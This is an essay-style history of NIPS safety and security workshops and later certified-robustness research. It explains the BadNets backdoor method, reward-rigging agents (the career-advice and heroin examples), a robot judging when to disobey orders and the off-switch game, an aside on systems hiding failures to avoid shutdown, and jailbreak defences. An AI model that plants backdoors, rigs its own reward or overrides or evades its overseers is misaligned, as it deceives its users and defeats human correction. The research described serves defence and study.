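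In a related paper, *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (2015), Mansour, Uriel Feige and Robert Schapire worked out the best strategies for both the filter and the adversary. Suppose there are four equally common messages, of which L1 and L2 are legitimate and S1 and S2 are spam. The adversary can garble L1 and S1 into the same text, and L2 and S1 into another. If he merges L1 with S1, the filter has to get one of them wrong, so he can force one mistake in four. The filter can limit him to that by giving up on S1 and treating both garbled texts as legitimate. In general, the filter should give up on the smallest set of messages that includes at least one from every pair of legitimate and spam messages the adversary can make identical. The adversary should merge the largest possible collection of these pairs in which no message appears twice. By a classical theorem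 in graph theory, the number of messages the filter gives up equals the number of pairs the adversary merges, so neither side can do better.

Feige, Mansour and Schapire also covered the case where the predictor must first learn from clean examples. Their method repeats the game. Each time, the adversary puts more weight on the corruptions that currently cause mistakes, and the learner finds the model that does best on the reweighted data. The learner needs only a routine that fits a model to ordinary data, and its error ends up close to the best possible. Mansour later extended the method from yes-or-no answers to many categories and numerical predictions in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018).

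This resembles the adversarial training in Goodfellow's title, but it comes with a proof. The proof requires a short list of possible corruptions, and the guarantee does not cover any corruption missing from that list. An attacker who may change every number in a picture by up to ε has far too many options to list. The method is therefore better suited to handling sensors that fail in known ways than to defending against spammers.

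### Predicting after a shift

Anqi Liu also framed prediction as a game, but her opponent was the unknown. Covariate shift is the kind of distributional shift in which the inputs change and the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. In Liu's earlier work with Brian Ziebart, an imaginary adversary picks the answers on the new data. He has to agree with the statistics of the training data and otherwise makes the predictor's life as hard as possible. The best reply, when the loss is the usual logarithmic one, has the form

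P(y|x) ∝ exp( [p₀(x)/p\*(x)] · θ·f(x, y) ),

where f lists the features of the example, and θ holds the learned weights. The ratio of the training distribution to the distribution in use is the textbook weight turned upside down. Instead of giving rare training examples a loud voice, Liu and Ziebart's method makes the predictor less confident wherever they were rare.

In the driving example, night scenes make up 1 percent of the training pictures but half of the scenes in use, so the ratio at night is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the learned weights give log-odds of 4 that an object is a pedestrian, the confidence would ordinarily be 98 percent. Multiplying by 0.02 lowers the log-odds to 0.08 and the confidence to 52 percent. With no night pictures in the training data, the ratio is zero and the prediction is exactly 50 percent.

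Such uncertainty is honest, but it makes the car of little use at night. The multiple feature views in Liu's title let designers assume that some features carry over better than others. Suppose an object's outline contributes 3 to the log-odds and its colour contributes 1, and the designers trust outlines to mean the same thing in the dark. The outline keeps its full weight and the colour's contribution shrinks to 0.02, so the log-odds are 3.02 and the confidence is 95 percent. Training data still cannot test the assumption about outlines, but designers have to state it feature by feature, so colleagues can challenge it. A year later Liu and Ziebart generalized the approach to other ways of scoring mistakes, in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017). Their method also needs an estimate of the ratio, which is hard to get for inputs as complicated as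 pictures.

Hill spoke about causal inference, which is the estimation of an action's effects, and about the lessons of a competition between automated methods and methods that analysts tailor by hand. Predicting the effect of a new policy is a kind of distribution shift problem, since the policy changes who gets which treatment. Later in the afternoon, Schrijvers discussed forecasters who misreport their beliefs to gain influence, which fit the organizers' question about training data from people who behave strategically.

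### From written objectives to learned ones

Kochenderfer, of Stanford, presented the aircraft collision avoidance system, which most obviously had lives depending on it of all the systems in the programme. Engineers compute its advice to pilots in advance, using a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to weigh the harm of a collision against the harm of a needless alarm. Their objective is short enough to write down and debate. Dragan (2016), in *Learning Reliable Objectives*, discussed systems that learn their objective. She had co-written the paper on value alignment at that week's main conference. Several posters also addressed learning objectives, and those that drew attention from people worried about the long term examined what can go wrong when a machine learns its goal from people.

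In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out three of the workshop's papers as relevant to long-term safety: one by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike, one by Smitha Milli and colleagues, and one by Zachary Lipton and colleagues.

#### Agents that influence the reward they are learning

In "Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning", Armstrong and Leike considered an agent that learns a person's reward while pursuing it, two steps that inverse reinforcement learning usually separates. Such an agent may have an incentive to influence what it learns so that it ends up with a reward that is easy to earn, and they discussed ways to weaken that incentive. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later defined the problem precisely in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

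Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever career the parent names. The child will collect 10 points for banker but only 1 for doctor, because banking is the easier career. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand, and they call the learning process *uninfluenceable*. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child asks the mother and collects 10 points. This process is *riggable*, because the child has chosen a career by choosing whom to ask.

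An intermediate case arises if each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The child then has an even chance of either career whomever it asks, so it cannot push the result in one direction. Yet when the parents would have disagreed, the answer still depends on whom the child asked, so there was no settled fact to learn. This can matter, as in a chess example where a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays and the agent earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the reward, so that it earns the point if its own side loses. Reversing leaves the chance that a white win is rewarded at one half, so the process is not riggable. The agent reverses it anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues proved that such cases disappear, on average, if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also proposed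 making any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what the person would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default behaviour.

An agent that can influence what it learns about its reward may even choose an action that is worse under every reward it might learn. Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes* explains the idea, and a commenter gave an example. If the agent gives a man heroin, it will see his ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and that asking him would have been worth 7. If it asks, he will refuse, and it will conclude that asking was worth 1 and giving heroin would have been worth −1. Asking is better under both conclusions, but the agent compares 5 for giving heroin with 1 for asking, so it gives him the heroin.

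The commenter suggested that the agent should judge each action by its current estimate of the reward and update that estimate only afterwards. This removes the temptation in this case, but it also removes the agent's reason to seek information. The robot stops to ask about a concert ticket only because it expects the answer to change what it does next.

Armstrong had raised the problem three months before the workshop, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). In the comments, two other safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, doubted that it arises in a well-built agent. They argued that in the standard Bayesian approach, a person's values are a fixed fact that the agent has incomplete evidence about and cannot change. In Taylor's example, the agent believes there is a 40 percent chance that the person likes heroin, which would make giving it worth 5, and a 60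 percent chance that the person dislikes it, which would make giving it worth −5. Giving heroin is then worth −1 on average. The agent does not give it, because it expects to learn the same amount from the person's words either way.

Armstrong answered that the agent needs a model of how people's words relate to their values, and that he had not seen a decent one. He said that an agent that assumes people are perfectly rational would conclude that a man who reports being happy at gunpoint enjoys having a gun pointed at him. Christiano's objection holds for an agent with an explicit model in which values come before words. The 2020 paper in effect concedes this, because in its uninfluenceable process the environment settles the reward before the agent acts. The objection leaves open whether designers can build that model for real people. The danger remains for agents that take a person's latest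 answer as the definition of success.

#### Off switches and disobedience

Milli's poster with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, "Should Robots Have Off Switches?", built on a simple game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has its own reason to let them switch it off.

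Krakovna said the poster was about the bad effects of making robots too compliant. These effects appear when the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 10 percent of the time and the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting only 8.9. A robot whose designers force it to wait therefore gives its owner less value.

Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, developed this into a general model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). At each step, a person who knows what she wants gives an order, and a robot that doesn't know what she wants decides whether to follow it. The person is *noisily rational*: she usually gives the better order, but makes more mistakes when the orders are close in value. She gives an order of value Q with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), so a larger β makes her more erratic. With β at 2,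 the value in most of their simulations, she picks an order worth 10 over one worth 8 about 73 percent of the time.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that infers a person's preferences from all her orders so far, and then does what seems best, never does worse on average than one that always obeys her. This is because obeying is always one of the robot's options. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. The more erratic she is, the more the inferring robot eventually gains over the obedient one, although it learns her preferences more slowly.

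All of this assumes that the robot's model covers everything people might want, and the more useful results concern robots whose models are wrong. A robot whose model omits something a person cares about obeys that person less than it should. If its model doesn't include souvenirs, it will treat an order to keep an old concert ticket as a mistake. Always obeying can be better in that situation. A robot that considers too many possible concerns, including irrelevant ones, errs towards obedience and still does better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues also found that a robot that adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most likely should nearly always follow the first order, since some set of preferences will usually justify it. If it would refuse the first order, its model is probably missing something and it should defer.

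They concluded that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience for now, warning that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Their simulations had ten actions and ten features and involved no real people, so they show the direction of these effects but not their size.

#### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addressed a more immediate problem. In a deep Q-network, a common reinforcement learning method, a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action and trains on a store of recent experience. Once an agent learns to avoid crashes, records of crashes drop out of the store. The network then forgets to avoid them, and the agent starts crashing again. The paper compared this to a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians every so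 often to remember that it shouldn't. A huge penalty for crashing does not help, because the penalty leaves the store along with the crashes.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, with a memory of its own. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm files the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. It keeps the dangerous states for good and trains the fear model on equal numbers of both, so that the model learns the probability F that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. The main network then learns from the target

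r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action a′ from there, and λ sets the strength of the fear. If λ is 0.5 and the fear model puts the danger at 80 percent, the target falls by 0.4.

Adding a penalty changes the agent's goal, which is ordinarily risky. By its March 2018 revision, the paper had two new co-authors and included a theorem that bounds the resulting loss in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best strategy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, the penalized agent loses at most λε of average reward. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1 percent, that is 0.005. The bound is weaker when the best strategy spends more time in dangerous states. A driver on a mountain road, for example, has to stay within a few feet of the edge for the whole trip, and an agent penalized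 for being near the edge may not make the trip at all.

Another theorem shows that the loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the model trains on more examples. The theorem gives no practical estimate because its proof contains a factor of 3,200. Even a simple fear model, with a complexity measure of 1,000, would need about 320 million examples to reduce the term containing that factor to 1 percent.

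In two toy problems, including the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the ordinary agent kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it went on learning, while the fearful agent learned to avoid them indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues also tested Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. The fearful agent earned more reward in Seaquest and Asteroids, and died less often in Asteroids. The largest improvement came in Freeway. The method needs someone to specify which states are catastrophic, and it needs some catastrophes to learn from. It therefore prevents repeated disasters but not the initial ones, which may matter most in a powerful system.

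### Twenty-nine papers on AI safety?

CSER's count of 29 papers is plausible for a full day with three rounds of poster announcements, but the official record isn't detailed enough to confirm it. NeurIPS's *Poster Spotlights I* (2016) page, for example, lists no papers.

Whether they were all papers on AI safety, as CSER wrote, depends on what the term covers. Krakovna was looking for work on long-term safety and named three papers, about a tenth of the total. She called her list "some papers", so there may have been more. She probably didn't miss many, though, since she had good contacts among the authors, including Leike and Lipton, who each had a paper on her list and commented on a draft of her report. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a broader definition that includes accidents in existing systems, and Liu's work on distributional shift also fits that definition. If the term also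 covered image-library bugs and tests for Google's production systems, it would mean little more than good engineering. The evidence shows only that 29 papers appeared at a workshop on reliability and that at least three of them addressed long-term safety.

Krakovna's report also shows that even a sympathetic reader counted little of the robustness research as long-term safety work. None of the six papers she highlighted from the whole conference was about adversarial examples or distributional shift. Most were about inverse reinforcement learning, and she hoped for more variety at the next NIPS.

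## Machine Learning and Computer Security, 2017, and Security in Machine Learning, 2018

Four months after the Sydney workshop, Steinhardt and Liang returned to NIPS with a narrower subject and new partners. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security* lists six organizers for the one-day meeting of 8 December 2017: Steinhardt and Liang, Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University, and Bo Li, Chang Liu and Dawn Song of Berkeley. They met in a hotel in Long Beach, California, with some help from Open Philanthropy. The whole day was about attackers, who had been one concern among several at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. A separate workshop the same week covered alignment.

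The two fields were already in contact. In September, Goodfellow and Steinhardt had opened the programme of an Army Research Office workshop on adversarial machine learning at Stanford, according to the welcome slides of Jha, Song and Swami (2017). The Long Beach organizers complained that machine learning still had no counterpart to the attack models and proofs that computer security relies on. Attackers can target a learning system in many ways, and the source of its data is hard to trace. Researchers also lacked a formal definition of security suited to such systems.

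The organizers listed nine topics in their *Call for Papers*, from spam detection to formal verification, and asked authors to explain the connection to security, for instance by describing an attack model. They also accepted papers of any length that had already appeared elsewhere, which makes sense if the workshop was mainly meant to introduce two fields to each other. Authors who used the later deadline heard back on 21 November, 17 days before the workshop.

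The morning began with talks on using machine learning for defence. Speakers discussed security at the Chinese payments company Ant Financial, the domain names that malware generates, and the detection of intruders in cloud services. The afternoon turned to attacks on machine learning systems, and the last session dealt with formal definitions and verification. The call for papers had promised one prize of $1,000 for the best paper, but the organizers honoured two papers, one on attack and one on defence.

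### BadNets: a backdoor in a supplied model

Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud company to do it, or downloaded a finished model and retrained part of it for their own task. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the prize paper on attacks, examined what a dishonest supplier could do. In its threat model, the customer chooses the network's structure and checks the finished model on test pictures the supplier has never seen. The supplier wants a model that passes this check but has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes it misbehave whenever the input carries a secret mark, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues, all at New York University, created the backdoor by adding marked pictures with false labels to the training data.

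They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. On ordinary digits, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. On digits with the trigger, the attack failed at most 0.09 percent of the time.

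Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American road signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each of the three networks classified more than 90 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, against 90.0 percent for a network without the backdoor.

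In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, a drop that the average hides. A customer who measured accuracy on each kind of sign separately, as Google's test checklist advises, might have noticed the drop, but only by comparing the network with an honestly trained one.

A backdoor can also survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. Its accuracy on clean signs was 74.9 percent, slightly better than the 72.7 percent of a network retrained from one without a backdoor, but its accuracy on signs bearing the trigger was only 61.6 percent. They then found the neurons that responded to the trigger and amplified those neurons' inputs twentyfold before retraining. Accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1 percent,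 against 70.2 percent for the network without a backdoor, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3 percent.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples. An adversarial example exploits a mistake in a model that was trained honestly, whereas a backdoored model does what its maker trained it to do. Networks normally learn to recognize features and treat them specially. Backdoors also resemble a long-term concern of the organizers of MIRI's robustness week in Berkeley, who had worried about a planning system that hides its failures to avoid being shut down. A BadNet does not plan, but it too performs well in the customer's tests and badly afterwards, so the tests don't reveal the backdoor.

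### A defence with a proof

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) won the prize for defence. Wong and Kolter, both at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a network that no attacker could fool by changing an input within a stated bound, even with full knowledge of the network.

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel in a picture of a digit by up to ε. The network turns every permitted picture into a list of ten scores, one for each digit. Wong and Kolter called the set of all these lists the *adversarial polytope*. If the right digit has the highest score in every list, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the picture. But the set has a complicated shape, and the time needed for an exact check can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

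Wong and Kolter therefore enclosed the set in a larger, simpler one. The larger set is *convex*, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It also has flat sides, so finding its worst point is a standard problem called a linear program. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the original set contains none either.

The complicated shape comes from the network's units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose a unit's input lies between −1 and 3. The graph of its output is flat as far as 0 and then rises to 3. Wong and Kolter let the output be any point in the triangle whose corners are the two ends of the graph and the bend. At an input of 0 the real unit gives 0, while the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. In general, if the input ẑ lies between l and u, on either side of zero, the output z has to satisfy

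z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, and z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

If l and u are both positive or both negative, the unit has no bend in that range and the description is exact. The method's drawback is the slack in the triangles, which adds up over many units.

Solving a linear program for each picture and each wrong digit would still take far too long. Each program has a companion, called its dual, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a guaranteed limit on how bad the worst point can be. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has almost the same form as the calculation that sends errors backwards through a network during training, so one backward pass gives a valid limit, though not always the tightest. They computed l and u the same way, layer by layer.

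The last step is to train on the worst case. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on each example x with label y. Wong and Kolter wanted to minimize

Σ max L(f(x + Δ), y), where no entry of Δ exceeds ε in size.

Nobody can compute that maximum quickly for a deep network, so training minimized an upper bound on it instead. The network learns both to recognize digits and to make the bound tight.

With ε at a tenth of the brightness range, Wong and Kolter could not rule out a successful attack on 5.82 percent of the test digits. This share, the *certified error*, includes the 1.80 percent that their network misread without any attack. A conventionally trained network misread only 1.07 percent, but a standard attack raised its error to 81.68 percent. The same attack raised the error of Wong and Kolter's network to 4.11 percent. Of 10,000 test digits, then, an attacker can make their network fail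 on 411, provably cannot on 9,418, and might on the remaining 171.

Steinhardt and Liang had developed a rival method with Aditi Raghunathan. It guaranteed an error of no more than 35 percent on the same digits but worked only for networks with two layers. On two-layer networks, neither method was clearly better, because Wong and Kolter's method had a lower certified error but a higher ordinary error.

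On a harder set of pictures, photographs of clothing, training for safety raised ordinary error from 9.36 to 21.73 percent, and certified error was 34.53 percent. Training took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as usual. The method also needed a separate pass for every number in the input, which Wong and Kolter called completely infeasible for large photographs.

A certificate covers only changes no larger than ε, so a network with a certificate on clean digits could still contain the one-pixel backdoor, because turning a black pixel white is ten times the permitted change. It does not cover other kinds of change either. Wong and Kolter mentioned the specially made glasses that had fooled face recognition software, and pictures that fooled a network after a slight rotation. On a new picture, the certificate shows that no small change would alter the network's answer, but that answer may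 be wrong. The method also flags some harmless pictures as possible attacks.

Half an hour earlier, Goodfellow (2017) had presented defences without proofs in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. One replaces each pixel's brightness with a code of separate digits, because ordinary networks respond too smoothly to small changes in their input. Goodfellow measured large improvements against direct attacks on some image datasets, called the result on a harder one "still very broken", and asked the audience to "please quit caring about MNIST". Wong and Kolter's main result was on MNIST, but they had a good reason to start with something small and provable. By the time their paper appeared at ICML, they could point out that attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to the latest ICLR before the review period ended.

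### The turtle and the rifle

A group of students from MIT brought a demonstration that adversarial examples can keep working in the physical world. Some researchers had been reassured that a picture that fools a model on a screen often stops working when printed and photographed at an angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) changed what the attacker optimizes. An ordinary attack looks for one altered picture that the model classifies as, say, a rifle. The new attack looks for a surface pattern that scores well on average over many random views of the object, with different angles, distances, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. It subtracts a penalty for patterns that look too different from the original.

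The attack averages the logarithm of the model's probability for "rifle", so a pattern that fails badly from some angles gets a low score. Suppose one pattern gives 99 percent from the front and 1 percent from the side, and another gives 60 percent from both. The average logarithms are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the second pattern scores higher.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, both altered to fool a widely used image classifier, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier had recognized unaltered prints every time. It labeled the altered turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labeled the altered baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. The target labels were chosen at random, not because they were easy to confuse with the objects. The attackers had full access to the classifier, and they tested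 only two printed objects against one model. In simulation, the average success rate across 200 objects was 83.4 percent.

### Dafoe's talk: a link or a shared room?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke about international security at 11 o'clock, between the talks on cloud intrusion and BadNets. Steinhardt chaired the session. Dafoe's slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, cover mass unemployment, monopolies, surveillance, the stability of nuclear deterrence, and a race between countries in which developers neglect safety. Dafoe warned the audience against dismissing a possibility because nobody can predict it: "Uncertainty does not imply futility." Andrew Ng had made roughly the opposite argument at the Montreal symposium two years earlier.

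Some evidence suggests that the organizers wanted a real connection. In their call, they invited "strategic analysis of present or future security / misuse risks" and promised to judge such papers on clarity and the importance of the question instead of technical novelty. Dafoe also suggested work for researchers, such as technical problems that matter for social ones.

The talk itself suggests otherwise. Dafoe's slides mention cyber capabilities in a list, but not adversarial examples, poisoned data or backdoors. They could have suited any audience, and Dafoe used nearly the same title seven weeks later for a talk to security scholars at Stanford, according to CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018). The closest connection to the workshop's technical work is a slide after the summary, on whether developers can prove to others that a system is safe. Countries that want to limit a race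 would need that kind of proof, and two of the day's talks were about proving things about networks. But Dafoe's slides give the topic only a heading, and none of the contributed talks discussed strategy. Strategy and security research mostly just shared a venue that day, though the organizers had hoped for more.

### Security in Machine Learning, 2018

Steinhardt and Papernot organized the next edition with Florian Tramèr, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Matt Fredrikson. It took place in Montreal on 7 December 2018 under the title Security in Machine Learning. The new title reflected a shift in subject to the weaknesses of learning systems themselves. None of the ten talks listed in NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2019) was about using machine learning to catch intruders or fraudsters.

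The organizers thought researchers still understood those weaknesses poorly. Designers had built learning algorithms for harmless settings, where data in use resemble the training data. Theory offered few tools for predicting performance on new data, and models gave no reliable estimate of their own confidence. According to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, the organizers also complained that most research covered only a few applications and threat models. They wanted invited speakers to connect security with accountability, formal verification and the social side of misuse. danah boyd, who studies technology and society, spoke about a sociotechnical approach, and another talk was about law. These talks continued the social strand, but no talk title mentioned international security or far more capable AI.

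#### Cheaper certificates

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) showed how to get better certificates from a cruder method. They began with an example of why testing with attacks is not enough. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten random starts could not make one small network misclassify an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

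Their method tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take, ignoring any connection between units. Suppose an attacker can move an input x between −1 and 1, one unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the right answer leads by 1.5 minus their sum. Only one unit can be active at a time, so the true lead never falls below 0.5. With intervals, both units can reach 1 together, which makes the worst lead −0.5, and the certificate fails. Wong and Kolter's triangles limit the units to at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which always add up to 1, so they give the correct worst-case lead of 0.5.

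Computing the intervals takes only about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, which let Gowal and colleagues train much larger networks. Training can also adapt the network until the intervals are tight. Training directly on the worst case was unstable, so they started with ε at zero, raised it slowly, and gradually shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss until the two counted equally.

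| Pictures | Largest change per pixel (share of brightness range) | Best earlier certified error | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 pixels square | 1/255 | none | 93.87% |

They measured these errors with an exact solver rather than the intervals. When the solver ran out of time on a picture, they tried a looser method and counted the picture as a failure only if that method also gave no answer in time. The digits were close to solved. Two in three small photographs had no certificate at a change of about 3 percent. On the reduced ImageNet, guessing would give an error of 99.9 percent, so the result is better than guessing but far from usable.

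#### Searching for rare failures

Another DeepMind team studied agents, which act over time and whose failures may be too rare for ordinary testing to find. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gave the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car is good enough.

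Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training data for this network. After 300,000 training attempts, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell only once in 110,000 attempts. So they used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. The tester then draws many starting conditions at random and runs the agent only on the one the network rates most likely to lead to failure. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 attempts instead of 110,000, about 3,100 times faster. On a driving simulator it needed 5 attempts instead of 1,000, about 198 times faster by their calculation.

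The same predictor helps to estimate how often an agent fails. Suppose 1 percent of race tracks are hard, and a car crashes on one in 100 hard tracks and never on the others, so its true crash rate is one in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 hard tracks sees about ten crashes, weights each by 0.01 because hard tracks are that rare, and divides the total by 1,000 to get the true rate. Random testing would need about 100,000 runs to see ten crashes. The 0.01 is the textbook weight for distributional shift, but here the tester chooses one of the two distributions and so avoids the usual need to guess their ratio.

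The search depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If training has removed the old weaknesses and left a new one, the predictor directs the search to the wrong places. The search would also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears among the starting conditions. But for failures that do resemble earlier ones, it is efficient enough to change what a developer can feasibly test.

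By 2019 other workshops also covered machine learning security. The *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* took place alongside a leading computer security conference in San Francisco in May 2018. The abstract of ICML's 2019 *Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* repeats the aims of the 2017 Long Beach workshop almost word for word, with privacy added.

### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

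Research on certificates has become a small, well-organized field with an annual competition for verification tools. Eight teams entered the sixth competition, which compared their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The test images are not much larger than they were. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels square. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), the digit network has 166,406 parameters and, like Wong and Kolter's, two layers with 16 and 32 channels followed by a layer of 100 units. Interval training is still the basis of some research, including *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms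 in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Its experiments ran on machines with four Nvidia H100 processors each, while Wong and Kolter used a single graphics card. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that another family of methods performs best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the hardest CIFAR-10 setting in the table above. These methods limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

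Certificates also exist for other threats. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives guarantees that a prediction stays the same if an attacker flips up to a certain number of training labels. This is the closest certified defense against BadNets, but the supplier in BadNets controls the entire training process, so no limit on flipped labels applies.

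For language models, the threat is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A defence called SmoothLLM changes random characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attacks' success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from data. The new guarantee is more believable, but its accuracy depends on the sample of attacks used for the estimate.

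Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random parts of the prompt and rely on the agreement among many answers. On Meta's Llama 3, this cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2 to 1.2 percent and kept 94.1 percent of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. Their certificate holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a fixed number of parts of the prompt. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, just as Wong and Kolter's didn't cover rotated pictures.

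## Aligned Artificial Intelligence, 2017

The alignment workshop met in Long Beach on Saturday 9 December 2017, the day after the security workshop. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud and Anca Dragan organized it with David Krueger, a doctoral student in Montreal. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud had run the Barcelona edition of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and Dragan had spoken there. Value learning, one of five headings in the Barcelona call for papers a year earlier, was the subject of the whole day in Long Beach.

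On the workshop's official page, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues observed that people who act for others often have incentives of their own, and expected the same problem with machines. They set three challenges. The first was to learn rewards that reflect what people want, from demonstrations, feedback or questions. The second was to build systems that cope with distributional shift, misspecified models and hostile data, which had also been the agenda of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. They suggested methods such as "knows what it knows" learning, in which a program must either answer correctly or admit that it can't answer. The third challenge was that users make mistakes and give incomplete instructions, while machines have limited information and computing time.

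The timetable that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published lists six half-hour talks, three 15-minute contributed talks, a five-minute slot, a poster session with 12 presenters and half an hour of open discussion. The talks on robustness took an hour, with Ian Goodfellow speaking on adversarial examples, Anqi Liu on covariate shift and William Wang on a safer way to classify. Most of the other speakers discussed how a machine should get its objective, which one talk had covered in Barcelona.

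### Getting an objective from people

Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan spoke on minimax-regret querying, a rule for choosing what to ask when a machine may ask people only a few questions about side effects. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen in 10 minutes by a route it knows is harmless, in 2 minutes across a rug, or in 6 minutes through a closed door, and it may ask about either the rug or the door. If it asks about the rug, it wastes at most 4 minutes, which happens when the answer is no and the door would have been fine. If it asks about the door, it could waste 8 minutes, because the answer may be no when the rug would have been fine. The rule picks the question with the smaller worst-case loss, so the robot asks about the rug. The rule needs no estimate of how likely people are to say yes, but somebody has to list in advance everything the robot might disturb.

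Gillian Hadfield, who trained in economics and law, spoke on incomplete contracting, an idea she also wrote a paper about with her son, Dylan Hadfield-Menell. No employment contract covers everything, and people manage because law and custom supply the missing terms. A mover paid by the box will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, but a robot rewarded for each box will not unless it has learned the customs too. The comparison explains why nobody should expect a machine's objective to be complete, but it doesn't explain how to teach the machine the missing terms.

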